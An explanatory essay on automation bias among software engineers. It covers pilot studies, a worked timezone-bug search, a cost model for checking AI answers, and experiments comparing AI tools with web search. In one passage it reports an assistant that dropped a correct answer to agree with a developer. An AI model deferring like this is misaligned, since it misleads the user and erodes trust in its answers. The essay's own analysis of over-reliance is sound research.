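# Automation bias and engineers' search skills: what happens when AI answers replace looking things up

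## What automation bias is and how engineers looked things up before AI assistants

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for information oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s while studying airline pilots, whose cockpits by then had computers that planned routes, monitored the engines and reported faults. Other researchers have since applied the term to artificial intelligence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

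Software engineering is a newer case. When a program failed, engineers used to look for the cause themselves. They read the program's output, searched the web and judged what they found. Many now turn first to an AI assistant, which answers questions or suggests code but leaves the engineer to act on the reply. Some use agents, which edit files and run commands themselves. The worry is that engineers who ask AI first will check and search less, and will eventually lose the skills they need to check its answers.

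### The cockpit studies

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace most of the dials. They traced the pilots' errors to a habit of using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". By that definition, the problem starts when people stop looking for information themselves.

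Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from an automated system. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which the automation reported a nonexistent engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a real fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down anyway.

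An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because an automated system did not flag it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the joint work, describes a laboratory experiment on these errors with 80 students and a simplified flight simulator. The students steered with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and when a gauge drifted into its red zone, they had ten seconds to press a button. Half had an automated aid that announced such events, but it failed to announce six out of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18, although both groups had the same gauges.

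The aid also gave six wrong instructions, all of which students could have caught by glancing at the gauges or the map. Students followed 3.92 of the six on average, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. The experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. Students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt they could hand responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds.

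The aid still improved the students' overall performance. Over all 100 events, those who had it responded correctly to about 89, against 84 for those who didn't. A study that counts only the errors from automation bias will miss this benefit.

### Bias and complacency

People in aviation already used the word "complacency" for what happens when an operator stops watching a machine that seems to run well. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in 2010. They describe complacency as reduced monitoring that occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Researchers measure it by comparing how many failures people catch under automation with how many they catch when they do the job by hand. An engineer who leaves an agent running and never looks at its log has become complacent. Automation bias concerns decisions and arises with systems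 that give advice. An engineer who acts on an assistant's wrong diagnosis has made a commission error, even if she read the diagnosis attentively.

Automation bias and complacency are hard to separate. Skitka took the near-perfect record of the unaided students as evidence that omission errors do not come from a general tendency toward complacency. That record does rule out the explanation that the errors came from people who were simply inattentive. But Parasuraman and Manzey use "complacency" to mean a reaction to automation, so failing to watch a gauge could count as either one. They concluded that the two phenomena overlap and that attention is central to both, and they found both in experts as well as novices.

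Skitka distinguished two ways people make commission errors. They may never look at the other instruments, or they may look at them and still give the aid more weight. A link to the documentation might help an engineer who never looked, but it does little for one who looked and believed the assistant anyway.

### One search, step by step

Programmers routinely searched the web long before AI assistants. *Analyzing Web Search Behavior for Software Engineering Tasks* (2019) drew on a million Bing search sessions in which engineers looked for documentation, debugging help and installation advice. In *Two Studies of Opportunistic Programming* (2009), Brandt, Guo and colleagues observed 20 Stanford students as each built a web chat room. The students spent 19% of their programming time on the web, in an average of 18 separate visits. Half of the visits lasted less than 47 seconds.

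Suppose an engineer's Python service crashes whenever it checks whether a login token has expired. She starts with the error output. Python prints a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when the program stopped, followed by the message "can't compare offset-naive and offset-aware datetimes." Reading this output takes skill because she has to find her own line of code among the library's lines and recognize that the error is about two kinds of timestamp, one with a time zone and one without.

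Next she writes a query. She leaves out her file and variable names, which mean nothing to anyone else, keeps the fixed wording of the message and adds "python". Knowing which words other people will have used takes skill, and searchers often picked up those words as they searched. One of the Stanford students began with "update web page without reloading php", learned from the results that the technique was usually called Ajax, and shortened the query to "ajax update php".

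She scans the results, passes over a page about another language and opens two forum answers in separate tabs. She has to judge sources quickly, and such judgements were often shallow. Brandt and colleagues saw students open several pages before evaluating any of them, then skim for surface signs such as heavy advertising or code displayed in colour.

The two answers disagree. One removes the time zone from the token's expiry time, so that neither timestamp has one, and the other adds a time zone to the current time. Either change stops the crash. To choose between them, she opens Python's documentation and learns that many functions treat a timestamp without a time zone as local time. Her tokens' expiry times are in UTC, the world's reference time. If she removes the time zone and compares the result with the local clock of a server in New York, tokens will keep working for four or five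 hours after they expire. Seeing this takes skill in combining sources, because neither forum answer contains the warning and the documentation does not mention her tokens.

Last, she tests the fix by setting her machine to New York time and trying a token that expired ten minutes ago. The service rejects it. The time zone matters because both fixes would have passed on a machine set to UTC.

Few real searches were this careful. When the Stanford students copied a snippet to fill in a detail they half knew, they usually trusted it and didn't test it right away. The snippet was typically correct, and the students introduced mistakes as they adapted it. They copied and pasted about a third of the code in their projects, and later researchers found that insecure code also spreads this way. The researchers had told the students to treat the work as a hobby project, which may have lowered their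 standards. Still, a fair comparison measures the assistant against the way people actually searched, including the shortcuts they took.

### The same error, put to an assistant

Now the engineer pastes the stack trace and the surrounding function into an assistant and gets a short explanation and a corrected line within seconds. A good current model will most likely return the right fix, which is to attach a time zone, but her work has still changed.

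| Step in the search | Skill | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the error output | Finding the fault in a stack trace | Becomes optional: she can paste it unread |
| Phrasing a query | Guessing the words others used | Moves: she decides how much code and context to supply |
| Scanning results | Judging sources quickly | Disappears |
| Comparing two answers with the documentation | Weighing and combining sources | Disappears unless she chooses to do it |
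| Testing the fix | Devising a test that a wrong fix would fail | Remains, or moves to the agent if she uses one |

The loss of the comparison step is the easiest to overlook. She knew there was something to decide because two forum answers conflicted. With a single fluent answer, she would have had no such warning, and even if it was the fix that strips the time zone, the crash would still have stopped.

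Al Haque, LaToza and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development*, surveyed 128 developers and interviewed 17 about this shift. The interviews support the first row of the table. One participant described developers who "just throw the error" at ChatGPT. The researchers also point to a change in who checks the answers. Other readers have usually voted on, corrected or disputed a forum answer before an engineer reads it, but an assistant generates a new answer each time, so each user has to check it alone.

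Some of the developers restored the missing steps themselves. They asked an assistant for keywords and then searched the web with them, or they put one question to several assistants and looked for conflicts. One checked an answer about a Python library against the official documentation and found that the answer had left out context and earlier steps. Another received correct information from an assistant, which then changed its answer to match what the developer was saying. Because this can happen, a follow-up question to the same assistant is a poor check. Verifying an answer means testing it against something else, such as documentation, a test run or a second independent source.

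Most of these developers had five years' experience or less, and they were describing older models, which made more mistakes than current ones. Better models give fewer wrong answers, but the developer who asks is still the only person who reads the answer.

The last row also changes with an agent, which can write and run the test. The engineer must still judge whether the test would have caught the wrong fix, and she needs to understand time zones to do so.

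### How much of the working day is at stake

Al Haque and colleagues open with an estimate that software practitioners spend about 32% of their day seeking and using information. The estimate appears to come from a 2011 paper by Gonçalves, de Souza and González, *Collaboration, Information Seeking and Communication*, which reported 31.90%. Gonçalves followed 14 developers at one organisation in Belém, Brazil, with a watch and a notepad for a total of about 51 hours.

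Much of what the observer recorded as information seeking in that figure was people asking each other things, not searching the web. The team worked in one open room, and three quarters of its collaborative time was face-to-face talk. Questions about implementation and business rules made up around 40% of the information seeking, or roughly 13% of the day. Another 45% went on sharing who had finished what and who would do what next. The 19% from Stanford is a better estimate of web use, though it describes students working with partly unfamiliar technology and no colleagues nearby. Neither number is a sound average for the profession.

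The breadth of the Brazilian figure is useful because assistants also replace questions to colleagues. One research engineer told Al Haque and colleagues that the company's chat channels for programming help had mostly gone silent, and admitted to being more likely to ask an AI than to ask the renowned scientist on the same team. A colleague can notice that a question is mistaken, so engineers who ask an AI instead may lose a check that web search records would not have shown.

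### What the evidence has to answer

To find out whether engineers check less when an assistant answers, researchers can watch for acts of checking, such as opening the documentation or running a test, or they can plant wrong answers and count how many the engineers accept. The share of wrong answers that people accept measures over-reliance. Researchers also need to measure under-reliance, the share of right answers that people reject, because someone who distrusts everything will show no over-reliance.

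Whether engineers search less depends on which kind of searching one counts. *10 Years Later* (Stolee, Welp and colleagues, 2025) analysed the logs of Google's internal Code Search, a tool that more than 100,000 people use to search the company's own code. The average stayed at about seven queries per user per working day from January 2022 to mid-2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. That is good evidence against a general collapse in searching during those years. But finding a place in the company's code is a different task from finding out what an error message means, and the data end before agents came into wide use. Even if engineers did search less, they would not necessarily check less, since an engineer can skip the forums and still run a demanding test.

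The hardest of the three questions is whether engineers lose skill. Aviation offers a partial precedent. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) covered research indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need when something unexpected happens. To show the same for engineers, someone has to take the assistant away and measure what they can still do, preferably more than once and months apart, because a single test cannot distinguish an engineer who has forgotten how to read a stack trace from one who never learned.

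## When checking an answer is worth the effort

Checking takes time, and a current assistant answers most everyday programming questions correctly. An engineer who checks less than she used to may be getting careless, or she may be spending her time well. A simple cost model helps to tell the two apart. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement of anyone's work. Checking an answer pays when

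p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check reveals the error, L is the cost of a missed error and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the time a check saves on average.

Suppose the engineer who asked an assistant about her login tokens needs 10 minutes to read the documentation and run a test. Suppose also that this check would expose a wrong fix 60% of the time, and that a wrong fix she misses would take up 300 minutes of somebody's time later. Checking then saves time on average if p, the probability that the assistant is wrong, is above 5.6%, which is 10 / (0.6 × 300). If the assistant is wrong one time in five, the check prevents 36 minutes of later work on average and is well worth the 10 minutes. If it is wrong one time in fifty, the check prevents only 3.6 minutes, and she does better to use the answer without checking.

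If her skills fade so that a check takes her 20 minutes and catches only 30% of errors, the threshold rises to 22%, and checking is no longer worth the effort even when the assistant is wrong one time in five. Higher stakes lower the threshold. If a missed error would use up 3,000 minutes, because expired tokens would keep opening customers' accounts, an engineer with the original skills should check even at p = 2%.

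| Situation | p | d | L (min) | c (min) | Average saving from a check (min) | Does it pay? | Average cost per answer (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak assistant | 20% | 0.6 | 300 | 10 | 36 | Yes | 34 |
| Strong assistant | 2% | 0.6 | 300 | 10 | 3.6 | No | 6 |
| Weak assistant, faded skill | 20% | 0.3 | 300 | 20 | 18 | No | 60 |
| Strong assistant, high stakes | 2% | 0.6 | 3,000 | 10 | 36 | Yes | 34 |
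| Strong assistant, high stakes, faded skill | 2% | 0.3 | 3,000 | 20 | 18 | No | 60 |

The last column adds the time spent checking to the time lost to errors that still get through, assuming she checks only when that lowers the total. Faded skill adds 26 minutes per answer when the assistant is weak or the stakes are high. With a strong assistant and ordinary stakes it adds nothing, since she wouldn't have checked anyway. She could lose the skill over months of routine work and notice only when something important came up.

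### When skipping a check is bias

An engineer who skips a check that isn't worth the effort is not biased. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), a study of fault detection, draws on earlier work by Moray and Inagaki to argue that nobody can judge whether people rely too much on a system without defining how much checking would be best. The students in Skitka's flight simulator checked too little by any such standard, because checking took only a glance at a gauge they knew to be accurate.

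Whether a check is worth the effort also depends on whose time is counted. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to verify the result, while the employer has its own stake in the outcome. Suppose that only 30 of the 300 minutes fall on the engineer and the rest on whoever is on call that night. Her own threshold is then 56%, and she will skip many checks that her employer would want. A warning about automation bias won't fix this, because the problem is her incentives.

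Bias arises when she misjudges the quantities, above all p. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates the time lost to this mistake, using a more detailed model in which a worker chooses how many minutes to spend checking and each further minute is less likely to reveal an error. In Lijo's example, a worker loses 600 minutes to each missed error. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes a task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted, provided the AI's true error rate is above about 8.5%. A worker who is ten times too suspicious loses only about 7 minutes.

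Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on an AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer checked financial briefs drafted by another AI, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it let wrong figures through in 22.5% of briefs. In every one of those briefs, it had not looked up a line that would have exposed the error.

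### What better assistants change

Better assistants lower p. Claude Haiku 5.5, the model that drafted Lijo's briefs, made no mistakes of its own in 140 of them, so we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that task is below 2.1%. An engineer can use the same arithmetic to work out how much evidence she needs before she can stop checking. In the token example, she would need about 53 right answers in a row to that kind of question to be 95% confident that p was under 5.6%. If the stakes were ten times higher, she would need about 540. She would also have to check every one of those answers thoroughly, because p is a guess until somebody has done so.

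The remaining errors may be harder to notice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash with questions about minor visual details in films. The models were often right, but all three failed the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Few people who needed to ask that question could spot a wrong answer by reading it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also suggests that wrong answers are hard to spot, since people who saw plain AI answers showed no significant tendency to check the wrong ones more than the right ones. When the interface displayed the AI's uncertainty about its output, participants reported searching the web for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones.

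People may also get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. In visual search, they miss rare targets more often than common ones. Lijo notes this effect, but the experiment could not test it, and it is still unclear whether the effect carries over to reading code.

Suppose a better assistant cuts p from 20% to 8%, but its errors are subtler, so d falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A check now saves 4.8 minutes but takes 10, so it is no longer worth doing, even though p is still above the old threshold of 5.6%. The engineer stops checking, and 8% of the answers she uses are wrong. That share is the same as when she checked every answer and missed four in ten of the errors, so her only gain is the 10 minutes she no longer spends checking each answer.

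Lijo reaches a similar result without assuming that errors get subtler. A worker who knows the AI's error rate should check for about 12 minutes when the rate is 10% and about 4 minutes when it is 2%. In both cases, about 0.85% of finished tasks still contain an error. Finished work contains fewer errors only when the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worth the effort. The exact figures depend on how quickly checking finds errors, and Lijo found that they shift under other assumptions.

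### What an acceptance rate hides

Suppose an assistant gives an engineer 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and she accepts 88 of the right ones and 7 of the wrong ones. Her over-reliance is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and her under-reliance is 2 out of 90, or about 2%. Neither figure can be calculated from her acceptance rate of 95% alone. A colleague who accepted all the right answers and 5 wrong ones would have the same acceptance rate, but an over-reliance of 50%. One who accepted 85 right answers and all 10 wrong ones would also have the same rate, but an over-reliance of 100%. If only 5 of the 100 answers were wrong, a 95% acceptance rate could mean that someone caught every error or none. The 97% rate at which users approve agents' actions has the same limitation.

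Even when researchers have planted the errors themselves, an over-reliance of 70% has several possible explanations. If an engineer's checks catch 60% of errors, she would miss 70% of them by checking only half the answers. She would miss the same share by checking every answer if her skill had faded so much that she caught only 30% of errors. An engineer who sensibly skipped every check, because the assistant was strong and the stakes were ordinary, would have an over-reliance of 100%. To call such a figure bias, researchers also need to know how much time and effort checking would have taken and what consequences the errors had.

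### Whether people respond to the cost of checking

People should weigh the effort of checking an answer against the stakes, but they may not do so in practice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether they do in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. When the AI gave no explanation, participants had to solve the maze themselves to check its suggestion.

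Over-reliance rose when the mazes grew from 10 by 10 squares to 25 by 25. In mazes of 50 by 50, it fell if the AI also highlighted its route, because participants could look for where the route ran through a wall. Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same information but were tedious to follow, and over-reliance was no lower with them than with no explanation. In one version, the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

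Participants relied on the AI less when checking was easier or a right answer was worth more, as the model predicts. They had practised with the AI beforehand and seen it make mistakes, which gave them a rough idea of p. Engineers don't usually get such a trial, and nobody tells them about most of the errors they miss.

Making a check easier can also make it less effective. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers more efficiently, and no less accurately overall, when they saw relevant passages from the source or an AI-written explanation. But the AI-written explanations made people rely more on answers that combined several pieces of information, such as lists and summaries. Such explanations lower c and may also lower d.

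People mention similar considerations when they describe their own checking. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they verified every answer, and 51% said they checked selectively. One participant was more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, the answer seemed illogical, or the subject was unfamiliar. Others checked only answers that looked wrong, which lets plausible errors through. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents named high stakes as a reason to double-check.

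It is less clear whether people know how good their checks are. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts by researchers who program. The programmers' confidence in evaluating the output was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone. An engineer who overestimates d will think her checks protect her more than they do.

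### The cognitive surrender experiments

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person gives a tool a defined job, such as arithmetic, and keeps control of the reasoning.

The three experiments, with 1,372 people, used seven short problems whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant, GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions from the researchers. It gave the correct answer on some problems and confidently gave the tempting wrong one on others.

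The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the problems, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. People with the assistant were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

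In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but did not clearly change how often people followed wrong answers. In the third, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each problem whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. Across all the experiments, people who consulted a faulty assistant followed it 73.2% of the time, and rejected its answer and found the correct one 19.7% of the time.

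Shaw and Nave count the 73.2% as surrender, but they infer it from the final answers, so someone who worked through the assistant's explanation and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied its answer. The figure is better read as a rate of over-reliance. It also covers only the occasions when people chose to ask the assistant, when they were presumably less sure of themselves. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a cleaner estimate of the harm, because Shaw and Nave randomized who had the assistant and when it was wrong.

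That drop is smaller than the gain when the assistant was right. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, having the assistant would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Current models are right far more often than that on such puzzles. Shaw and Nave describe surrender as "not inherently irrational".

The third experiment is harder to reconcile with the cost model. Participants who got feedback could find out that the assistant was often wrong, and they had money at stake, yet they still followed more than half of its wrong answers. Some of them probably couldn't solve the problem themselves, so thinking longer would not have exposed the error. The results don't show how many lacked the ability and how many could have caught the mistake but didn't try.

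In five experiments with 3,132 participants, Marcoccia and colleagues asked people six questions about film details and let them decline to answer any of them. The researchers deliberately used a model that failed on such questions, so its advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, people with AI got 10% of answers right, compared with 28% for those without it, but their average confidence was higher, at 76 out of 100 versus 30.

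In that second experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked the AI for help on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for participants without these incentives, and with AI available they got 17% right, compared with 10%. The stakes changed behaviour slightly, in the direction the cost model predicts. Participants may have been making sensible trade-offs based on a badly mistaken p, since the assistants they used in daily life were right far more often than this one.

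Engineers used to open the documentation when they noticed they didn't know something. If an assistant's answer removes the feeling of not knowing, they may never consider whether the answer is worth checking.

### How lost skill leads to less checking

As an engineer's skill fades, d falls and c rises, and both changes make checking less worthwhile. If she then checks less, she also gets less practice, so her skill may fade further even if she is never careless.

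The change may be abrupt. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker's best choice is usually to delegate a task completely or not at all, so a tiny difference in the ability to catch errors can determine whether a worker verifies the AI's work or hands the task over. They also find that a better AI can lead some workers to delegate more than is good for their employer, even though the workers are fully rational. Because the model treats each worker's ability as fixed, it supports the claim that weaker skill leads to less checking but doesn't address whether skill then declines further as a result.

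*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) offers some evidence for that other step. With generative AI, students spent less time on maths problems and retained less knowledge. According to the paper, calculators and search engines made students much more efficient without that decline, because students still did the reasoning. But students are building a skill for the first time, and an engineer with ten years of practice may lose hers much more slowly.

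If the loop does operate, the original formula undervalues checking, because it counts only the errors caught today. It also omits the loss of shared understanding that *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) calls "cognitive debt". Software teams build up this debt when they adopt AI output with little scrutiny, and they sometimes accept it on purpose in exchange for speed. If v is the value of a check as practice and as a way of understanding the system, checking is worthwhile when p × d × L + v is greater than c. With the strong assistant and ordinary stakes, the errors caught are worth 3.6 minutes and a check takes 10, so v would have to exceed 6.4 minutes. v is hard to measure and probably differs a great deal between a throwaway script and a login system. But an engineer who ignores it and follows the original formula for every answer can check too little over a career.

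## Experiments comparing AI answers with web search

Researchers have assigned some people to an AI tool and others to a search engine, then given everyone the same questions. The assignment has to be random because people who choose AI may already differ in skill or patience from people who choose search. Most of these experiments used models that made far more mistakes than current ones, so they are better evidence about how people behave than about today's tools.

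### Choosing between two cars

For *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) recruited 90 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants imagined running a delivery service and made five choices, each between two sport utility vehicles. The right choice was the vehicle with more cargo space, measured with the rear seats folded down, relative to its length. Some participants used a plain search engine built on Bing, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that replied in sentences and did not retain earlier queries.

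Four of the five pairs were routine. On those, people with the AI tool chose correctly about 95% of the time and people with the search engine about 92%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the tasks, the AI users averaged 1.6 minutes per choice and the searchers 3.4.

The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers picked it because their AI tool tended to give its cargo space with the seats up, which made a roomy vehicle look cramped. On this pair, 93% of the searchers chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI users.

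Accuracy on the fifth pair rose steeply with the number of queries:

| Queries on the fifth pair | AI users | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Two | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Four or more | 11 | 11 (100%) |

People differed in how they phrased their questions, not in whether they checked the answers. Nobody, including those who asked more questions, asked for a measurement again after seeing a wrong one. Most of the 23 who asked once and got it wrong had pasted the task instructions into the tool, while the seven who asked once and got it right had reworded them. Those who made four or more queries had probably asked for one measurement at a time, and GPT-3.5 answered all of their questions correctly. In every group, people chose the right car if all the figures they received were right, and the wrong car otherwise.

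The 47% therefore understates how completely people relied on the tool. Twenty-seven people received a wrong answer and all 27 acted on it, so over-reliance was 100%. They also had a clue, since the tool was reporting very little cargo space for a large vehicle. Afterwards the AI users rated their results as no less reliable than the searchers rated theirs. (In a second experiment, with a tool that highlighted doubtful figures, people were much more likely to ask again.)

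It's less clear that the searchers were more vigilant. Many of them landed on specification or comparison pages that listed the measurements they needed, with no planted errors, so the experiment compared a wrong AI answer with mostly accurate web pages. To compare vigilance fairly, researchers would also have to add a page with a wrong figure to the search results and count how many people believed it. The AI users were at a further disadvantage because the only tool the experiment gave them for checking an answer was the AI that had produced it.

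The 47% is also not an estimate of how often AI users go wrong in ordinary use. Suppose one choice in 20 is like the fifth pair, and the two groups do equally well on the other 19. AI users would then be right about 2.3 percentage points less often overall (0.05 × 46) and would still finish in about half the time. That may be a good trade-off for someone comparing cars, but probably not for an engineer whose mistake leaves expired login tokens working.

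### What the search group was allowed to use

Four experiments made a similar comparison with students who program. *Which is a better programming assistant?* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. *Rocks Coding, Not Development* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tested students on short puzzles and bug fixing. The other two experiments were connected to university courses. *Understanding Help-Seeking Behavior of Students Using LLMs vs. Web Search* (Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues, 2024) studied database queries, and *Comparing the Utility, Preference, and Performance of Course Material Search Functionality* (Pasquarelli, Koutcheme and Hellas, 2024) studied questions about web development.

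All four used GPT-3.5 or the ChatGPT of 2023. They differ most in what each side could consult.

| Study | Participants | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 44 students, three to five per group on each task | ChatGPT and nothing else | Stack Overflow and nothing else |
| Wang and colleagues | 109 students with work experience | ChatGPT and the whole internet | The whole internet |
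| Kumar and colleagues | 39 students | ChatGPT, or a chatbot set up by the instructor | Any search engine and the pages it led to |
| Pasquarelli and colleagues | 14 students | A chatbot that retrieved course pages | A search bar covering the same pages |

The restriction to Stack Overflow explains the most lopsided result. On one algorithm puzzle, all five students who had only that site scored zero, while the five with ChatGPT averaged 72 out of 100. Over three such puzzles, the averages were 5.0 with Stack Overflow and 38.7 with ChatGPT. Stack Overflow holds answers to questions that other people have already asked, and its users' most common complaint was that it had too few answers. These students couldn't go on to the documentation or another search, as an engineer normally would if she couldn't find her problem on one site.

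On a task that required calling software libraries to read text from images, participants scored an average of 56.2 with ChatGPT and 27.4 with Stack Overflow. Each group had only three people. Two of the Stack Overflow users never got the libraries installed and scored zero, but the third scored 82.3, higher than anyone using ChatGPT.

On debugging, however, Stack Overflow users scored higher, averaging 84.2 against 65.9 for ChatGPT users. This is the result closest to the case of an engineer with a stack trace. A plausible reason is that Stack Overflow helps with what some students called "explicit exceptions", errors that print a fixed message which earlier programmers have already looked up. But too few people took part for the result to be strong evidence. On the first debugging task, the ChatGPT users scored 0, 90, 90 and 100, and the Stack Overflow users all scored 90. Without the zero,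 the ChatGPT users would have had the higher average on that task. On the second, with three people in each group, Stack Overflow users averaged 78.3 and ChatGPT users 61.7. A current model would most likely find the bugs in both short programs straight away.

### Adding ChatGPT to the web

Wang and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a more realistic comparison. Both groups could search the web and copy code from it, so the experiment measured what ChatGPT added to ordinary searching. The participants came from one university in Beijing and had at least a year's experience in software organizations, mostly as interns.

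On the coding puzzles, ChatGPT cut the average time from about 45 minutes to 37. Solution quality averaged 86 out of 100 with ChatGPT and 78 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the more realistic task, fixing two bugs in a small program from GitHub, ChatGPT made no clear difference to time (34 minutes with it, 36 without) or to quality (74 and 71). The people who had just fixed bugs with it still rated it 14.4 out of 20 as a productivity aid.

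The averages combine very different ways of working. Six of the 31 people in the AI group for the puzzles barely used ChatGPT and relied mainly on web search. Among the 25 who had ChatGPT for bug fixing, eight pasted in the code and instructions and asked it to fix everything, without ever trying to understand the task themselves. They often gave up or submitted poor work. Twelve had ChatGPT explain parts of the code and then discussed possible fixes with it. One of them spotted two faults in its suggestion and got a corrected version back. The other five read the code unaided and asked ChatGPT only narrow questions, such as how a library worked, which a web search could also have answered. They were often among the fastest.

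Those five tended to be the better developers, so their speed may not have come from their method. The eight who handed everything over to GPT-3.5 ran into trouble within the hour because it couldn't do the job. A 2026 agent would probably fix both bugs for someone who had never read the code. That person would score well, and the experiment would no longer show that they couldn't have judged the fix.

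### Two classroom comparisons

Kumar and colleagues asked third-year students to write two database queries in SQL, with up to 15 minutes for each. Every student used the instructor's chatbot for one query and either web search or ChatGPT for the other. The quality of the queries did not differ significantly among the three sources of help, though the averages were higher with either AI than with web search. The comparison between ChatGPT and web search rests on separate groups of 18 and 21 students, too few to show that the two work equally well.

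The instructor's chatbot was set up not to give students the answer. Students sent it more than twice as many messages as they sent ChatGPT or a search engine, but they made about the same number of changes to their final query and did not find the work more demanding. Like the car experiment, this result is a reason not to treat the number of messages or searches as a measure of checking. People may ask again because a tool withholds information or because the question needs to be split up, without doubting the answers they already have.

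Pasquarelli and colleagues compared a chatbot with a search bar that drew on the same course pages. The chatbot searched the pages for relevant passages and passed them to GPT-3.5 along with the student's question. Each student did five tasks with each tool. With 14 participants, the researchers ran no statistical tests, but they looked closely at how answers went wrong and found errors with both tools.

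On two tasks that required students to summarize a long page, the chatbot cut the average time from 148 seconds to 87 and from 234 to 118, but scores were lower. It had often retrieved the wrong page or none and then made up an answer, which students often relied on. The researchers blamed poorly worded questions for much of this. Students often opened the pages that the chatbot linked to, so they were not simply trusting it throughout.

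Students also made mistakes with the search bar. When asked to list good practices for storing passwords, some read only the passage the search had highlighted. All seven searchers wrote that a system should hash passwords (scramble them irreversibly), but only two added that it should salt them (mix random data into each password before hashing). This resembles an omission error, because the searchers missed what the tool had not highlighted. The chatbot listed all the practices at once, and its users scored better. The search bar was faster for simple look-ups. Students took 23 seconds with it to find the grade for a score of 86%, and 49 seconds with the chatbot.

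At the end, 11 of the 14 students preferred whichever tool they had used second, and the other three wanted neither. People's stated preference between AI and search can apparently depend on the order in which they try them.

### What people learn while searching

The engineer with the login tokens learned something about time zones while finding a fix. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested whether people lose this kind of learning when an AI combines the sources for them, in seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. They argue, in the abstract reprinted in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), that a ready-made summary keeps people from finding and combining sources themselves, and that they gain shallower knowledge even when the core facts are the same.

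Participants researched a topic with Google or ChatGPT and then wrote advice on it for a friend. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, the researchers judged depth of knowledge using participants' own reports, human ratings and text-analysis software. By these measures, AI users knew less in every experiment. In some experiments both groups received identical facts, so omissions by the AI can't fully explain the gap.

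infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes a test in which 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had researched it. They found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

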